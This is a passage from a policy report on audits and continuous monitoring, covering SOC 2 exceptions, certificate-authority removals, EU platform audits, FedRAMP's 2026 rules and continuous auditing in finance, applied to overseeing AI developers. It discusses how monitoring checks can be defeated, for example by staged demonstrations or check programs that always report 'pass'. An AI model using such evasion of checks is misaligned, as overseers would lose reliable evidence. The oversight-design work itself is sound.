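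She could accept the risk, since most of the weaknesses are gone, but a competitor with the recipes could do the manufacturer lasting damage. Leaving would take months and interrupt work on alloys that are already public. She decides to compensate by moving the unreleased recipes to the manufacturer's own computers and keeping the software for everything else. The supplier has until 1 December to send a scan showing the last three weaknesses are fixed, and it must start its next audit period on 1 July so there is no gap. If it misses the December date, the manufacturer will not renew the contract.

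She made this decision with a fair amount of help from the supplier. A customer with less bargaining power might not have received the scan.

### Whether readers do this

The limited evidence suggests that many readers do not get this far. *Trust, Because You Can't Verify* (Kelso, Soneji and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 13 people who manage educational technology at seven American universities. Before buying, their universities ask suppliers to complete questionnaires and sometimes to provide SOC 2 reports. One interviewee said that the security staff could not check every statement by every supplier, and another said that the university had no audit process after the purchase. Contracts lasted three to five years. If a supplier replaced one of its own suppliers during that time, the university would probably find out only at renewal. Some interviewees did better by sharing information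 with other universities, and one said that the largest suppliers respond only when universities complain together.

Interviews with 13 people cannot show how common this is. In *No Silver Bullet* (2025), an interviewee at a Danish software company gave a similar account from the seller's side, saying clients were "basically satisfied" once they had a report from a large audit firm. ProcessUnity's *The State of Third-Party Risk Assessments 2026* (2026) found that 53% of the companies surveyed believed their assessments of suppliers were effective, while 49% measured whether they were. ProcessUnity sells software for such assessments, so its survey is weak evidence too.

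Inspections of auditors provide better evidence. When a company uses an outside firm to process its transactions, the company's financial auditor often relies on a report about that firm. According to the Center for Audit Quality's *Auditing Information Produced by a Service Organization* (2017), inspectors had found that some auditors obtained the report but did not evaluate it, and others ignored the months between the end of the period it covered and the end of the financial year. The PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024) describes an audit in which the auditor relied on a supplier's controls but did not test the user controls that the report required. Some auditors skipped these steps even though inspectors may check their work, so a busy purchasing department might skip them too.

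The PCAOB does not give a rate for this failure. In both 2021 and 2022, about 17% of its inspectors' written comments to audit firms involved poorly tested data and reports, but that figure includes data from the audited company as well as from suppliers. Its *Staff Update 2024 Inspection Activities* reports that serious deficiencies of all kinds became less common in 2024. A skipped step does not mean the accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality, which speaks for the audit profession, points out in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that only one of the 312 audits inspected in 2025 led to a restatement.

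Regulators leave the duty to respond to an exception with the report's reader. The Federal Reserve and other American banking agencies state in their *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* that using a supplier does not diminish a bank's responsibility to operate safely. Examiners can ask a bank what it did about an exception, but most companies that buy software have no such examiner.

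### Browsers and certificate authorities

Browser makers, who read the audit reports of certificate authorities, have much more power. Each browser comes with a list of the authorities it trusts. If its maker removes one, people see a warning page when they visit websites that use that authority's certificates, and the websites' owners have to buy certificates elsewhere. Browser makers removed three authorities, and in each case something other than the yearly audit exposed the problem.

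DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority whose customers included the Dutch government. PricewaterhouseCoopers had certified that its management system met two European standards for issuing certificates. In June 2011 an intruder broke into its systems and issued 531 fraudulent certificates, which may have compromised up to 300,000 users in Iran, according to iTnews' *DigiNotar investigators uncover woeful security*. The investigators found that DigiNotar lacked basic security controls. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, explains in *Operation Black Tulip* that DigiNotar did not promptly tell its customers or the authorities, and for almost two months eavesdroppers could read Iranian users' email.

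The public learned of the attack in late August because Chrome warned an Iranian user about a false Google certificate. Chrome had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to issue certificates for Google's sites, and DigiNotar was not on it. Google, Microsoft and Mozilla then withdrew trust from every certificate DigiNotar had issued, and the company went bankrupt within weeks. Schultze (2011), in *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability*, asked on a Mozilla mailing list whether DigiNotar's audit had been current at the time of the attack.

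Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public certificate logs. Before an authority issues a certificate, it submits it to several logs run by different organisations. Each log returns a signed timestamp, promising to add the entry. The logs are designed so that their operators cannot delete or alter entries without detection. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates without these timestamps, so an authority gains nothing by keeping a certificate out of the logs. Anyone can search the logs, and website owners can look for certificates they never requested. Outsiders can therefore get a nearly complete list of certificates without the authority's help, which auditors can seldom do for the records they examine.

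The logs were central to the case of Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, which outside auditors examined every year. In 2015 Google used the logs to find a certificate for google.com that Symantec's staff had issued during a test without Google's knowledge. Symantec first reported 23 such test certificates. After Google found more, Symantec looked again and reported another 164 for real websites and 2,458 for addresses that nobody had registered. In January 2017 a researcher, Andrew Ayer, found further improper certificates in the logs, some of which a Korean partner had issued on Symantec's behalf. Google concluded that Symantec had not supervised its partners properly and that at least 30,000 certificates were in doubt, while Symantec put the number at 127. Chrome withdrew trust in Symantec's certificates in stages during 2018, by which time Symantec had sold the business to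 a competitor, DigiCert.

Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates, although there had been no attack or known harm to users. Over six years, it said, Entrust had repeatedly broken the rules and failed to make promised improvements. Google drew on the incident reports that certificate authorities publish when they find they have issued a certificate improperly, and did not mention audits. Entrust's *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024) blamed a misreading of the rules and said the further errors made while correcting it were unrelated to security. Even if correct, this explanation does not address the complaint about broken promises. Entrust's responses were public, unlike management's responses in a SOC 2 report, and browser makers could compare them with what Entrust did next.

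The logs also let Google limit the damage to Entrust's customers. Chrome rejected certificates that the logs had timestamped after 11 November 2024 and kept accepting older ones until they expired. An authority that puts a false date in its own certificate still cannot backdate a timestamp from someone else's log. Apple and Mozilla set their own cut-off dates later that month, according to DigiCert. With DigiNotar, nobody could be sure which certificates were genuine, so the browser makers had to reject them all.

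Audits may still help here by leading other authorities to fix problems that never became news. These three cases are a biased sample because they are the ones in which the ordinary checks had failed.

### Large platforms under the Digital Services Act

EU law relies on a public reply instead of the threat of removal. Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether they meet duties such as assessing risks to users and explaining why they removed posts, then gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".

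If the opinion is anything but positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timeframe. The platform then has one month to adopt an audit implementation report describing how it will carry them out. If it rejects a recommendation, it must explain why and describe what it will do instead. It must publish both reports within three months of receiving the audit. A SOC 2 customer gets much less, since management may answer an exception with a sentence or not at all.

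Platforms published the first of these audits in November 2024, and several had negative overall opinions. The overall opinion is not very informative, because under the EU's detailed rules for these audits, a negative conclusion on any duty makes the whole opinion negative. A platform that failed one duty gets the same overall opinion as one that failed ten, which is almost the opposite of the problem with unqualified SOC 2 opinions.

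The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, and it can open an investigation without an audit finding. It opened its investigation of X in December 2023, before the first audits were due, and fined the company €120 million two years later. So it is hard to say how much the audits add to the pressure on platforms, though they give officials and researchers a list of admitted weaknesses to return to the following year.

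### Who could act on an exception at an AI developer

In the invented release-gate example, customers used a model for 62 hours before the head of safety signed its evaluation report. The table shows who might act on such an exception.

| Reader | What it could withhold | What might stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Business customers | Contracts and renewals | Most of the possible harm would fall on other people, and rival developers may have no audit at all |
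| Insurers | Cover, or a lower premium | They have little data on past losses, and a catastrophe could exceed any policy |
| Regulators | Permission to operate, if the law requires it, or part of the company's money through fines | American state laws rely mainly on disclosure and fines |
| Investors | New funding | A delayed release could reduce the value of their shares |
| The board | Approval for the next release | It depends on management for information and may have approved the schedule |

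Business customers are the natural readers of a SOC 2 report because their own data is at risk. The manufacturer in the earlier example could protect itself by moving its recipes. A bank that uses a chatbot to draft letters has no similar way to reduce the risk that the same model helps a stranger make a weapon. It can only accept the risk or leave, and leaving would not make it harder for the stranger to use the model unless many other customers left too. Customers would therefore probably care less about this exception than about a leak of their documents.

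Insurers could have more influence over companies that build products on top of a model than over the model's developer, since losses from those products are smaller and more frequent. Investors could make clean audits a condition of funding, but they would have to write that condition into the contract before paying.

New York's fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with yearly revenue of $500 million faces a maximum fine of 0.2% of revenue for a first violation, compared with up to 6% under the Digital Services Act.

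The cloud companies that resell AI models are the closest equivalent to browser makers. A cloud company could stop offering a model to new customers while existing ones finished their contracts, much as Chrome did with Entrust. But Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic, so the companies best placed to act have a financial interest in the developers. Their contracts with the developers would also need to give them access to the audit results.

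The board is the only reader in the table that could routinely act before the next release. It can get the auditor's finding immediately, while customers might wait more than a year for a yearly report. In the example, the board could forbid further releases until the deployment system blocks unsigned models and the auditor has tested the block. The developer could make this rule harder to waive under commercial pressure by writing it into the safety framework in advance. If a control on the agreed short list failed, the company would make no new release until the auditor had retested it. The auditor could then check in the following period whether the company had kept this dated promise, and outsiders could see from the release dates whether it had waited.

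## Monitoring between assessments, as FedRAMP does it

FedRAMP requires cloud providers to keep sending evidence to the US government agencies that use them after the first assessment, whereas a SOC 2 customer has to ask the supplier what has happened since the last report. FedRAMP is changing how this works. As of December 2026, many providers still send monthly packages of scans and lists, while new applicants under its "20x" programme run automated checks and report every quarter.

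### The monthly packages

FedRAMP calls the older model Rev5, after the fifth revision of the government's catalogue of security controls. It has five steps.

1. An independent assessor tests the service against a set of controls, 323 of them for a service of moderate sensitivity. An agency reads the results and decides whether to accept the risk of using the service.
2. Every month the provider scans its operating systems, databases, web applications and other software for known weaknesses and shares the results.
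3. It also sends an updated Plan of Action and Milestones, a list of open weaknesses with a date for fixing each one. The usual limits are 30 days for a serious weakness, 90 for a moderate one and 180 for a minor one.
4. Every year the assessor runs its own scans and retests some of the controls, choosing them so that it covers them all within three years.
5. Before making a significant change, such as moving to another data centre, the provider asks for approval.

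QuesTek's customers learned of its unfixed weaknesses from a SOC 2 report issued after the period it covered had ended. Under FedRAMP's older model, an agency that read the monthly lists could have seen each weakness that passed its deadline on the next list.

Who had to read the monitoring reports depended on who had approved the service. According to FedRAMP's *RFC-0026 Clarifying CA-7 Continuous Monitoring Expectations for Rev5 Providers*, a Joint Authorization Board of officials from the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration oversaw the services it had approved itself. For every other service, each agency customer had to read the reports itself, and a provider with several agency customers had to hold a monthly meeting for them. In July 2024 a White House memorandum ended the board's role. Agencies that had relied on the board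 then had to read the reports themselves, and FedRAMP admits that the requirements changed "unexpectedly and abruptly".

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, had already found that agencies did not always do their part. *Cloud Security* (2023) examined 15 systems at four departments and found that the departments had written plans for continuous monitoring but had not always carried them out. An earlier GAO report, *Cloud Computing Security* (2019), found that 15 of 24 agencies sometimes used cloud services that had not gone through FedRAMP, whose providers therefore sent no monthly packages. One of these agencies used 90 such services.

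### What FedRAMP thinks went wrong

FedRAMP (2025) described itself as having been "a program operating in crisis" in late 2024. Approval took more than a year and sometimes almost two, and the program had approved only a little more than 350 services in 13 years.

The monthly routine also had a design problem. FedRAMP used to set a number for most controls, such as how often a provider had to do something. According to a set of notices from FedRAMP (2026), almost no provider tried to exceed the requirement. Providers required to do something every 30 days aimed for every 30 days, even when their ordinary commercial service did it daily. FedRAMP has now removed most of these numbers and requires providers to state what they actually do.

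FedRAMP's new rules also abolish the lists of open weaknesses because, as *What's Changing in 2026* explains, providers mostly used them to leave weaknesses unfixed for a long time. A provider now has to give the agencies that use its service a list of the weaknesses it has accepted. This is more honest, although a provider could presumably accept the same weaknesses as before.

Requiring prior approval for changes slowed updates. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that under the old rules, a provider had to give 30 days' notice before any significant change. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) cites access to new capabilities "without undue delay" as a reason for moving to notification.

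### The Consolidated Rules for 2026

FedRAMP released the Consolidated Rules on 24 June 2026, and they took effect on 4 July. They sort services into four classes. Classes B, C and D correspond to the old low, moderate and high levels, and Class A is a new entry level. The rules also change both of FedRAMP's tracks, Rev5 and its eventual replacement, 20x.

**Automated checks.** Under 20x, a provider must show that it achieves a set of Key Security Indicators, which are short statements of a security outcome. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) includes one that requires the provider, wherever reasonable, to change its systems by redeploying recorded versions instead of editing the systems directly. FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026) for the preview of the rules put the number of indicators at 46, down from 60 in the pilots, and warned that more than 150 other rules also apply.

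The certification rules from FedRAMP (2026) require Class C providers to have at least two automated ways of checking that each indicator is true, and Class D providers at least four. Class B providers should have at least one. One indicator covers account management, so a Class C provider might check the leaver rule in two ways. One program could compare the list of departed employees with the open accounts. Another could try to log in to each server as an invented employee whom the personnel system lists as departed. The comparison would miss open accounts on a server that keeps its own list, but the login attempt might succeed there and expose the problem.

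In the pilot rules, FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* required providers to check computer systems at least every seven days and anything else, such as training, at least every three months. Providers also have to keep a history of the results. The June rules called for at least six months of history in Class C and 18 months in Class D, and FedRAMP merged that rule into a similar one in October.

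**Quarterly reports.** Every three months the provider sends agencies Ongoing Certification Report. FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026) requires each report to cover the entire time since the previous one, which prevents the gaps that SOC 2 allows. The report has to summarise:

- changes made, and changes planned for at least the next three months;
- weaknesses the provider has accepted;
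- incidents that FedRAMP requires it to report, or an attestation that there were none;
- what the provider learned from any incident and what it changed.

Agencies must review every report, and they can ask questions. The provider must then circulate an anonymized summary of the questions and answers, so an agency with few security staff can benefit from the questions a larger one asked. In Classes C and D, the provider must also hold a quarterly meeting, which FedRAMP recommends scheduling three to ten working days after the report. FedRAMP also asks providers to avoid sending reports at the beginning or end of the quarter, because hundreds could arrive in the same week.

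Agencies can look at the underlying certification data as well as the summary. FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) requires a provider that denies an agency access to tell FedRAMP within five working days. Under the preview edition of FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), an agency must tell FedRAMP if something in the reports might lead it to stop using the service.

Providers now send quarterly reports instead of monthly packages, but the checks behind the reports run more often than the old scans, and agencies can see their results over time. The weak point is independence, because the provider runs the checks and writes the report, and an outside assessor examines the service only once a year. In SOC 2 terms, this is continuous monitoring with a yearly audit. The assessor can make the monitoring more trustworthy by testing the programs that run the checks, since a program that always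 returned "pass" would hide any failures.

Class A relies on an audit done outside FedRAMP. A provider can qualify with a SOC 2 Type II report from the past 12 months, together with any bridge letter and the expected date of the next report. It also has to meet a short list of FedRAMP's own rules and explain how it meets them, because FedRAMP considers "see SOC 2 report" unhelpful.

### Notice in place of approval

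Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), the provider decides what type of change it is making, and the type determines the notice it gives.

| Kind of change | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary software patches | No notice |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to a new service | Notify agencies within 10 working days after finishing |
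| Transformative | Adding an AI feature that uses federal data in a new way, such as training on it | Notify agencies 30 working days before starting, again 10 working days before, and within 5 working days of finishing and of completing the checks |
| Change of class | Moving from Class B to Class C | Get a new assessment |

In its two AI examples, FedRAMP classifies a new model by what happens to the customer's data rather than by what the model can do.

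A provider has a reason to call a transformative change adaptive, since it can then notify agencies after making the change. FedRAMP requires every notice to explain the choice of category and name the person who approved it. The provider must also keep records of how it assessed each change, including those it decided were routine, and show them to FedRAMP on request. Agencies can see 12 months of past notices. An assessor could use these notices and records to look for changes in the wrong category, starting from the provider's deployment logs so that she also finds changes nobody classified.

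In an emergency, the provider can make any change and send the notices afterwards. For a transformative change, FedRAMP recommends an outside review before the work starts, but only of decisions that need human judgement. FedRAMP can also require a particular provider to get prior approval again as a condition of a corrective action plan.

### What is compulsory in December 2026

The dates differ by rule and by type of provider. The table draws on FedRAMP's pages for each set of rules and its timetable for 20x.

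| Rule | New 20x applicants | Services already in the 20x pilots | Services already certified under Rev5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer FedRAMP's urgent messages | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Find and report weaknesses by the new method | Compulsory from 7 December | Compulsory from 7 December | Compulsory from 7 December |
| Quarterly reports | Compulsory | Optional until 1 January 2027 | Optional until 2 April 2027 |
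| Notices by kind of change | Compulsory | Optional until 1 January 2027 | Optional until 1 January 2027 |

A certified service that misses one of these dates has to agree a corrective action plan, and it loses its certification if it still doesn't follow the rule when the grace period ends. The grace period for the new method of dealing with weaknesses ends on 7 March 2027. FedRAMP's *Important Deadlines* sets 1 February 2028 as the end of every grace period. FedRAMP will take no new Rev5 applications after 11 June 2027, and existing Rev5 certifications will last until at least the end of 2028 unless the government decides otherwise.

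FedRAMP had planned to make the new method for handling weaknesses compulsory in June 2027. It brought the date forward by almost six months after the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, ordered federal agencies on 10 June 2026 to fix weaknesses according to risk. The order gives priority to weaknesses that are exposed to the internet, or that attackers are known to use or could exploit automatically. FedRAMP concluded that monthly scanning, which most Rev5 providers still relied on, was "insufficient". Coalfire's *FedRAMP NTC-0014 New Rules New Expectations for Cloud Service Providers* reports critics' worry that providers will race to satisfy the automation and reporting requirements without becoming much more secure. The worry is reasonable, but there is little evidence so far either way.

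Rules that change this fast create the same difficulty as a safety framework that changes during an audit. For some of FedRAMP's rules, the grace period originally ended with the first assessment completed after 1 January 2027, so the criteria could change while an assessor was working. To fix this, FedRAMP replaced "completed" with "started" the day after it published the final rules, according to their *Changelog* (2026).

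### Revoking a certificate

The new rules depend on FedRAMP's willingness to remove providers that ignore them, and FedRAMP has begun with a very easy test. In September 2025, CISA issued an emergency directive about Cisco equipment, and FedRAMP's messages about it did not reach many providers because nobody was maintaining their inboxes. FedRAMP now sends every provider a test message each quarter. In the first test, 80% of services responded, according to FedRAMP's *Testing Readiness* (2026).

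By the third test, in July 2026, a provider could lose its certification for failing. FedRAMP (2026) reported that 652 services responded and 10 did not, even after it sent several reminders and asked the agencies using those services for help. It published the names of the 10 and gave them until 4 August to submit a plan, or they would lose their certification the next day. Providers that had responded late also had to submit plans, but FedRAMP named them only to the agencies.

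The improvement from 80% to 99% suggests that a real deadline works for a task as small as answering an email, but it is weaker evidence about harder duties. In spring 2026 FedRAMP proposed escalating penalties for Rev5 providers that failed to hold their monthly meetings or share their monthly data. The first failure would bring a corrective action plan and a notice to all agencies, the third would bring a public summary of the failures, and a fifth within 12 months would bring revocation. A provider could have withheld its data for four months before losing its certification. In June FedRAMP dropped nearly all its extra guidance on individual Rev5 controls, where the penalties would have gone, and moved its requirements into the new rules.

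### The 20x pilots

In 2025, FedRAMP ran its first pilot of the automated checks, in which 26 volunteer providers attempted to automate the initial checks for every indicator (FedRAMP, 2026).

The second pilot ran from 18 November 2025 to the end of March 2026 and tested the method at the moderate level. Only certain providers could take part, including those that had passed the first pilot and some AI services. AWS, which hosts many such services, says participants had to automate the checks for at least 70% of the indicators. FedRAMP (2026) reports 14 qualifying submissions. A first group, limited to three participants, received authorisation on 6 March, and six more providers had received it by 27 April.

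FedRAMP's conclusions are mostly favourable. It found that providers could build the checks into tools they already had, and that users trusted a provider more when they could see its results over time. Reviews went faster when the provider clearly defined what counted as a failure and when the assessor had read the code behind each check. Participants also liked not having to rush to finish paperwork just before an audit. That rush is another form of the "review-time behavior" that Homewood and colleagues worry about.

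The assessors were less comfortable. They valued the collaboration but were unsure how deeply to test and how much to cover, and FedRAMP accepts that they need more guidance. This seems to be the most important finding for anyone copying the method, because two assessors could do very different amounts of work on the same set of checks.

The pilots show that willing providers can produce this kind of evidence and that FedRAMP can review it quickly. They don't show whether the services became more secure, and FedRAMP was judging its own project. There has been little experience since then, as the first full 20x certification in Class C came only in November 2026, according to FedRAMP's dated record (2026).

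### Four failures

In May and June 2023 a hacking group linked to China broke into Microsoft's Exchange Online and read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary. The group had a key that Microsoft made in 2016 for signing consumer logins, and a flaw in Microsoft's software let that key open government mailboxes too. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, concluded in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys in 2021, after a replacement caused an outage, and it did not know how the group had obtained this one.

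The service had FedRAMP authorisation at the time. A monthly scan looks for known weaknesses in software, so it would probably have missed both the old key and a flaw that Microsoft had not noticed. The State Department discovered the theft through detailed mail logs, which Microsoft sold as an extra at the time. The board recommended that FedRAMP periodically re-examine old authorisations and hold special reviews after serious incidents. The government dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating another Chinese campaign.

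GCC High is a version of Microsoft's office software for government bodies and contractors with sensitive data. ProPublica reported in March 2026 that FedRAMP's reviewers had spent years asking Microsoft for detailed documents on how the service protected data, and had written that they lacked confidence in assessing its security. FedRAMP authorised it anyway in December 2024, partly because agencies were already using it widely. Microsoft defended the product. If the report is right, the reviewers had found the problem, but the government already depended too heavily on the service to refuse it.

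In December 2025 federal prosecutors charged a former product manager at a government contractor with fraud and obstructing audits. They allege that in 2020 and 2021 the manager misrepresented a cloud platform's security controls and told colleagues to hide its true state from assessors during tests and demonstrations. Automated checks would make staging a demonstration harder, because someone would have to falsify months of results, but they would not detect a system the company had left out of the assessment.

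FedRAMP said in 2026 that most providers had not been properly following its long-standing rules on reporting incidents, so agencies reading the monthly packages could not assume that an incident would appear in them. The quarterly attestation that no incident occurred should help a little, because a provider that hides an incident now has to make a false written statement.

### What would carry over to an AI developer

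Much of the quarterly report would transfer to AI developers with few changes. A developer could report the models it released or began using internally, its planned changes to its safety framework, its incidents (or an attestation that there were none), and the weaknesses it has accepted. The accepted weaknesses may be the most useful item. For example, a developer that monitors most but not all of its internal AI agents would have to name the uses it does not monitor. The quarterly summaries on internal use that New York and Illinois will require would be a natural place for this.

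The automated checks would suit controls that leave electronic records, such as access to model weights or a deployment system that blocks unsigned models. They would do little to verify a judgement that the risk from a model is low. FedRAMP's experience with minimum numbers suggests that a company whose safety framework requires a review at least every six months will probably do one every six months, however many models it releases in between. A regulator could copy the contact test almost at once, at very little cost.

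Other parts of FedRAMP's monitoring work because the government is the customer. Federal law makes agencies responsible for the security of their own information, so somebody at each agency has a duty to read the reports, while an AI developer's ordinary customers have no such duty. Providers also share sensitive details more readily with agencies they have contracts with than they would with the public. And FedRAMP can cut a provider off from federal customers, a penalty that matters much less to a developer that earns most of its money elsewhere.

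AI developers are already entering the programme. FedRAMP put OpenAI's ChatGPT on its list of prioritised AI services in September 2025. But a FedRAMP certificate, like a SOC 2 report, does not cover a model's dangerous capabilities. The government could require tests for these in its contracts. It would have the most influence before its agencies came to rely on a particular developer's models, which it might then find as hard to refuse as GCC High.

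## Automated evidence, as continuous auditing in finance uses it

In continuous auditing, an auditor runs the automated checks, which FedRAMP leaves to the provider. Large companies have tried continuous auditing on their finances since the late 1980s. It has suited their internal auditors much better than the outside firms that sign opinions on their accounts.

### The AT&T billing system

Miklos Vasarhelyi and Fern Halper published an early and influential account of such a system in 1991. They had developed it at AT&T, whose internal auditors worried that a fault in one of the company's largest computer systems could be very expensive. Vasarhelyi (1996), in *CPAS/CCM experiences*, explains how it worked:

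1. The billing computers already produced regular reports for managers. An added instruction sent a copy of each report to a separate computer that the auditors used. This was the only change to the billing system.
2. Software picked certain figures out of the reports and stored them in a database.
3. From these it took metrics, such as the number of bills due to go out, the number held back because of serious errors, and the total amount billed.
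4. It then checked whether the metrics agreed with each other. The amount billed, for example, should equal the value of the invoices received, minus those that failed a check, adjusted for any change in the invoices held over.
5. If a result differed from its standard by too much, the software raised an alarm.

Experience with the system suggested four levels of alarm. The lowest covered faults in the audit software itself, and the second covered small operational problems that managers could handle. Larger problems went to an auditor to investigate, and a serious crisis went to both the auditor and senior management.

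It was hard to decide how much was "too much". Vasarhelyi illustrates this with an invented long-distance telephone business that receives records of calls on magnetic tape. On average, 2.3 tapes make up one dataset, and one dataset contains 130,000 calls. A call costs $0.71, and 47% of customers get a 25% discount. The company should therefore bill, for each tape:

130,000 ÷ 2.3 × $0.71 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.47) ≈ $35,400

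A day with 100 tapes should produce about $3.5 million in bills. But if the number of tapes per dataset varies between 1.8 and 2.8, the total could be from $2.9 million to $4.5 million. Alarms set at those limits would not go off if a fault lost a tenth of the bills on an average day. The auditors could narrow the range by setting a separate standard for each kind of supplier, since small independent telephone companies in the example average 0.7 tapes per dataset and the large Bell companies average 2.7.

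The auditors could now run a test daily that they had previously run once a year, but setting this up took a lot of work. Knowledge of the billing process was scattered among manuals, flowcharts, managers and the software itself. Vasarhelyi admits there was "very little validation" of the rules the team wrote into the system. The first of the two financial systems they tried the software on was also changing rapidly, so the team started with a few basic tests and added more as the auditors used it. An auditor at an AI developer would probably have to work the same way.

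### Testing settings and testing transactions

Later systems followed two approaches. One tests the settings that are supposed to enforce a control, and accountants often call this continuous control monitoring even when auditors do it. The other tests the transactions themselves.

Suppose a company's accounting software has a setting that stops employees from approving their own purchases. An automated test could check every night that the setting is on. It would miss an administrator who switched the setting off for an hour at lunchtime, but a test of transactions would find any purchase that the same person entered and approved in that hour. Vasarhelyi describes a manager who may approve purchases up to $1,000 and splits larger ones into several orders. The approval limit works correctly on each order, so only a test that adds the orders together would detect the split.

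Siemens tried the first approach in its American internal IT audit department. Alles, Brennan, Kogan and Vasarhelyi reported on the pilot in 2006, in a paper since reprinted as *Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls* (2018). The pilot software ran separately from the company's main business system and could read its data but not change it. The team started from the department's existing audit programme, written for human auditors, and had to turn its steps into exact rules. They concluded that auditors greatly underestimate how many of their procedures they could formalise. They still had to reorganise the programme, because some steps combined automatable checks with judgements that software could not make.

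The pilot also showed that alarms can arrive faster than people can deal with them, which the researchers called an alarm flood. This is hard to avoid when few payments are improper. In an invented example, a company makes 500,000 payments a year, of which 50 are improper, and a test catches 90% of the improper payments and wrongly flags 1% of the proper ones. The auditors would get 45 real alarms and about 5,000 false ones. At half an hour each, the false alarms would take 2,500 hours, which is more than one person's working year. After a hundred false alarms in a row, that person might well stop reading carefully. The Siemens team's answer was to rank the alarms and send each one to the person responsible for that area. This spreads the work but does not reduce the number of false alarms.

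According to Treasury & Risk's *Raising Red Flags* (2008), Siemens later tested transactions too, using software from ACL, a maker of audit tools, to check purchases from order to payment. An analyst quoted in the article says companies need a separate tool because business software does not usually check data as it passes between applications.

Some controls don't suit either approach. Compact's *Continuous Control Monitoring* gives the example of a finance chief and a chief executive who must sign a document while in the same room. Vasarhelyi also points out that a supervisor who signs off a clerk's work can notice something odd even if it breaks no rule, and that automation removes this check when it replaces the supervisor.

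### An opinion that stands until the auditor withdraws it

An auditor who can test every day could in principle also give an opinion every day. A 1999 joint study by the Canadian Institute of Chartered Accountants and the AICPA considered audit reports issued at the same time as the events they covered, or shortly afterwards. One version became known as the evergreen report. An investor who opened it on 3 May would read an opinion valid on that date, and the opinion would remain valid until the auditor changed or withdrew it. A Japanese article on the study, *継続監査制度確立の条件* ("Conditions for establishing a continuous audit system"), predicted that investors who could look into a company's databases at any time would also want assurance at that moment, so the yearly audit report would become less important.

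With an evergreen opinion, daily tests and three days to investigate an alarm, readers could learn of a failure in about four days, while ANS Group's customers could have waited 461 days. This applies only to failures the tests can detect. An opinion that changes only when something goes wrong also looks the same whether all the tests passed this morning or the testing software crashed in March, so the auditor would at least have to publish the date of the last completed test next to the opinion.

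The Japanese article's prediction has not come true. Outside auditors still give their opinion on a listed company's accounts once a year.

### Why internal auditors took it up

Continuous auditing spread further among companies' own auditors. *Putting Continuous Auditing Theory into Practice* (2018), a reprint of a paper on lessons from two pilots, cites a 2006 PricewaterhouseCoopers survey in which half of the responding firms used some form of it and most of the others planned to soon. In another survey, described in Compact's *Continuous Auditing Continuous Monitoring (CA/CM)*, 85% of respondents said that internal auditors had introduced continuous auditing or monitoring at their company. These numbers probably overstate how established it was, since "some form" could mean one script that searches for duplicate payments. Much of the use in the following years was in experiments and pilots.

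Internal auditors had good reasons to try continuous auditing. *GTAG 3 Continuous Auditing*, guidance from the Institute of Internal Auditors, mentions managers' and boards' fatigue with overlapping reviews and the chance to lower the cost of checking controls. An internal audit department also builds its tests for one company and can use them for years. An outside firm has to rebuild them for each client's systems and may lose the client before recovering the cost.

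Liability is probably a bigger obstacle. An outside auditor who signs one opinion a year can be sued over it. If her opinion were valid every day, an investor who bought shares on Tuesday could blame her for not withdrawing it until Wednesday. Withdrawing it could also make the share price collapse, so she would be under great pressure to wait until she was certain. She would have to decide each day whether her opinion could stand, while dozens of alarms might be unresolved, most of them false.

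A continuous auditor would also depend on the client's systems. At AT&T, the audit software worked from the billing system's reports, so a false report would have given a false result. A yearly auditor has this problem too, but she has time to confirm some figures with banks and customers.

The last obstacle is independence. Suppose an outside auditor's software finds duplicate payments every night, and the finance staff learn to wait for her list before canceling them. Her software has become one of the company's controls, and at the end of the year she would be giving an opinion on her own work. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids a listed company's outside auditor from taking over its internal audit work. Internal auditors face a milder form of this problem, which they can address by giving the test to the finance department and periodically checking that the department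 runs it and acts on the results.

### What investors get between yearly audits

Investors in large American companies get three kinds of document rather than continuous assurance, and the auditor checks each kind to a different degree. The table gives the long-standing rules for the largest listed companies. In 2025 the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission said the agency would propose letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter.

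| Document | Deadline | What the outside auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| Annual report | 60 days after the year ends | Audits the accounts for the year, and gives an opinion on the controls over financial reporting as of the year's last day |
| Quarterly report | 40 days after the quarter ends | Reviews the accounts, mainly by asking questions and comparing figures |
| Report of a material event, such as a merger or the departure of the chief executive | Usually four business days | Nothing |

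The quarterly review gives only limited assurance, and the company has to publish the auditor's review report only if it states that an auditor carried out a review. The review is useful mainly because the auditor sees the figures every three months and may notice a problem before the yearly audit.

The auditor's opinion on controls applies to a single date, so it can leave out a failure earlier in the year. If an important control failed from February to October, and the company replaced it in November and had time to show that the new one worked, the auditor could give a clean opinion as of 31 December. A SOC 2 Type II report covering the same year would record the failure. Companies must disclose serious weaknesses and significant changes to their controls in their quarterly reports, so investors would probably still learn of the failure, but from management rather than the auditor. AI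 developers would do better to follow SOC 2 on this point.

### Logs that an AI developer could test

An AI developer's computers record much of the activity that its safety framework covers. The table lists four logs that could feed automated tests, who could defeat each test, and a separate record that might show they had done so.

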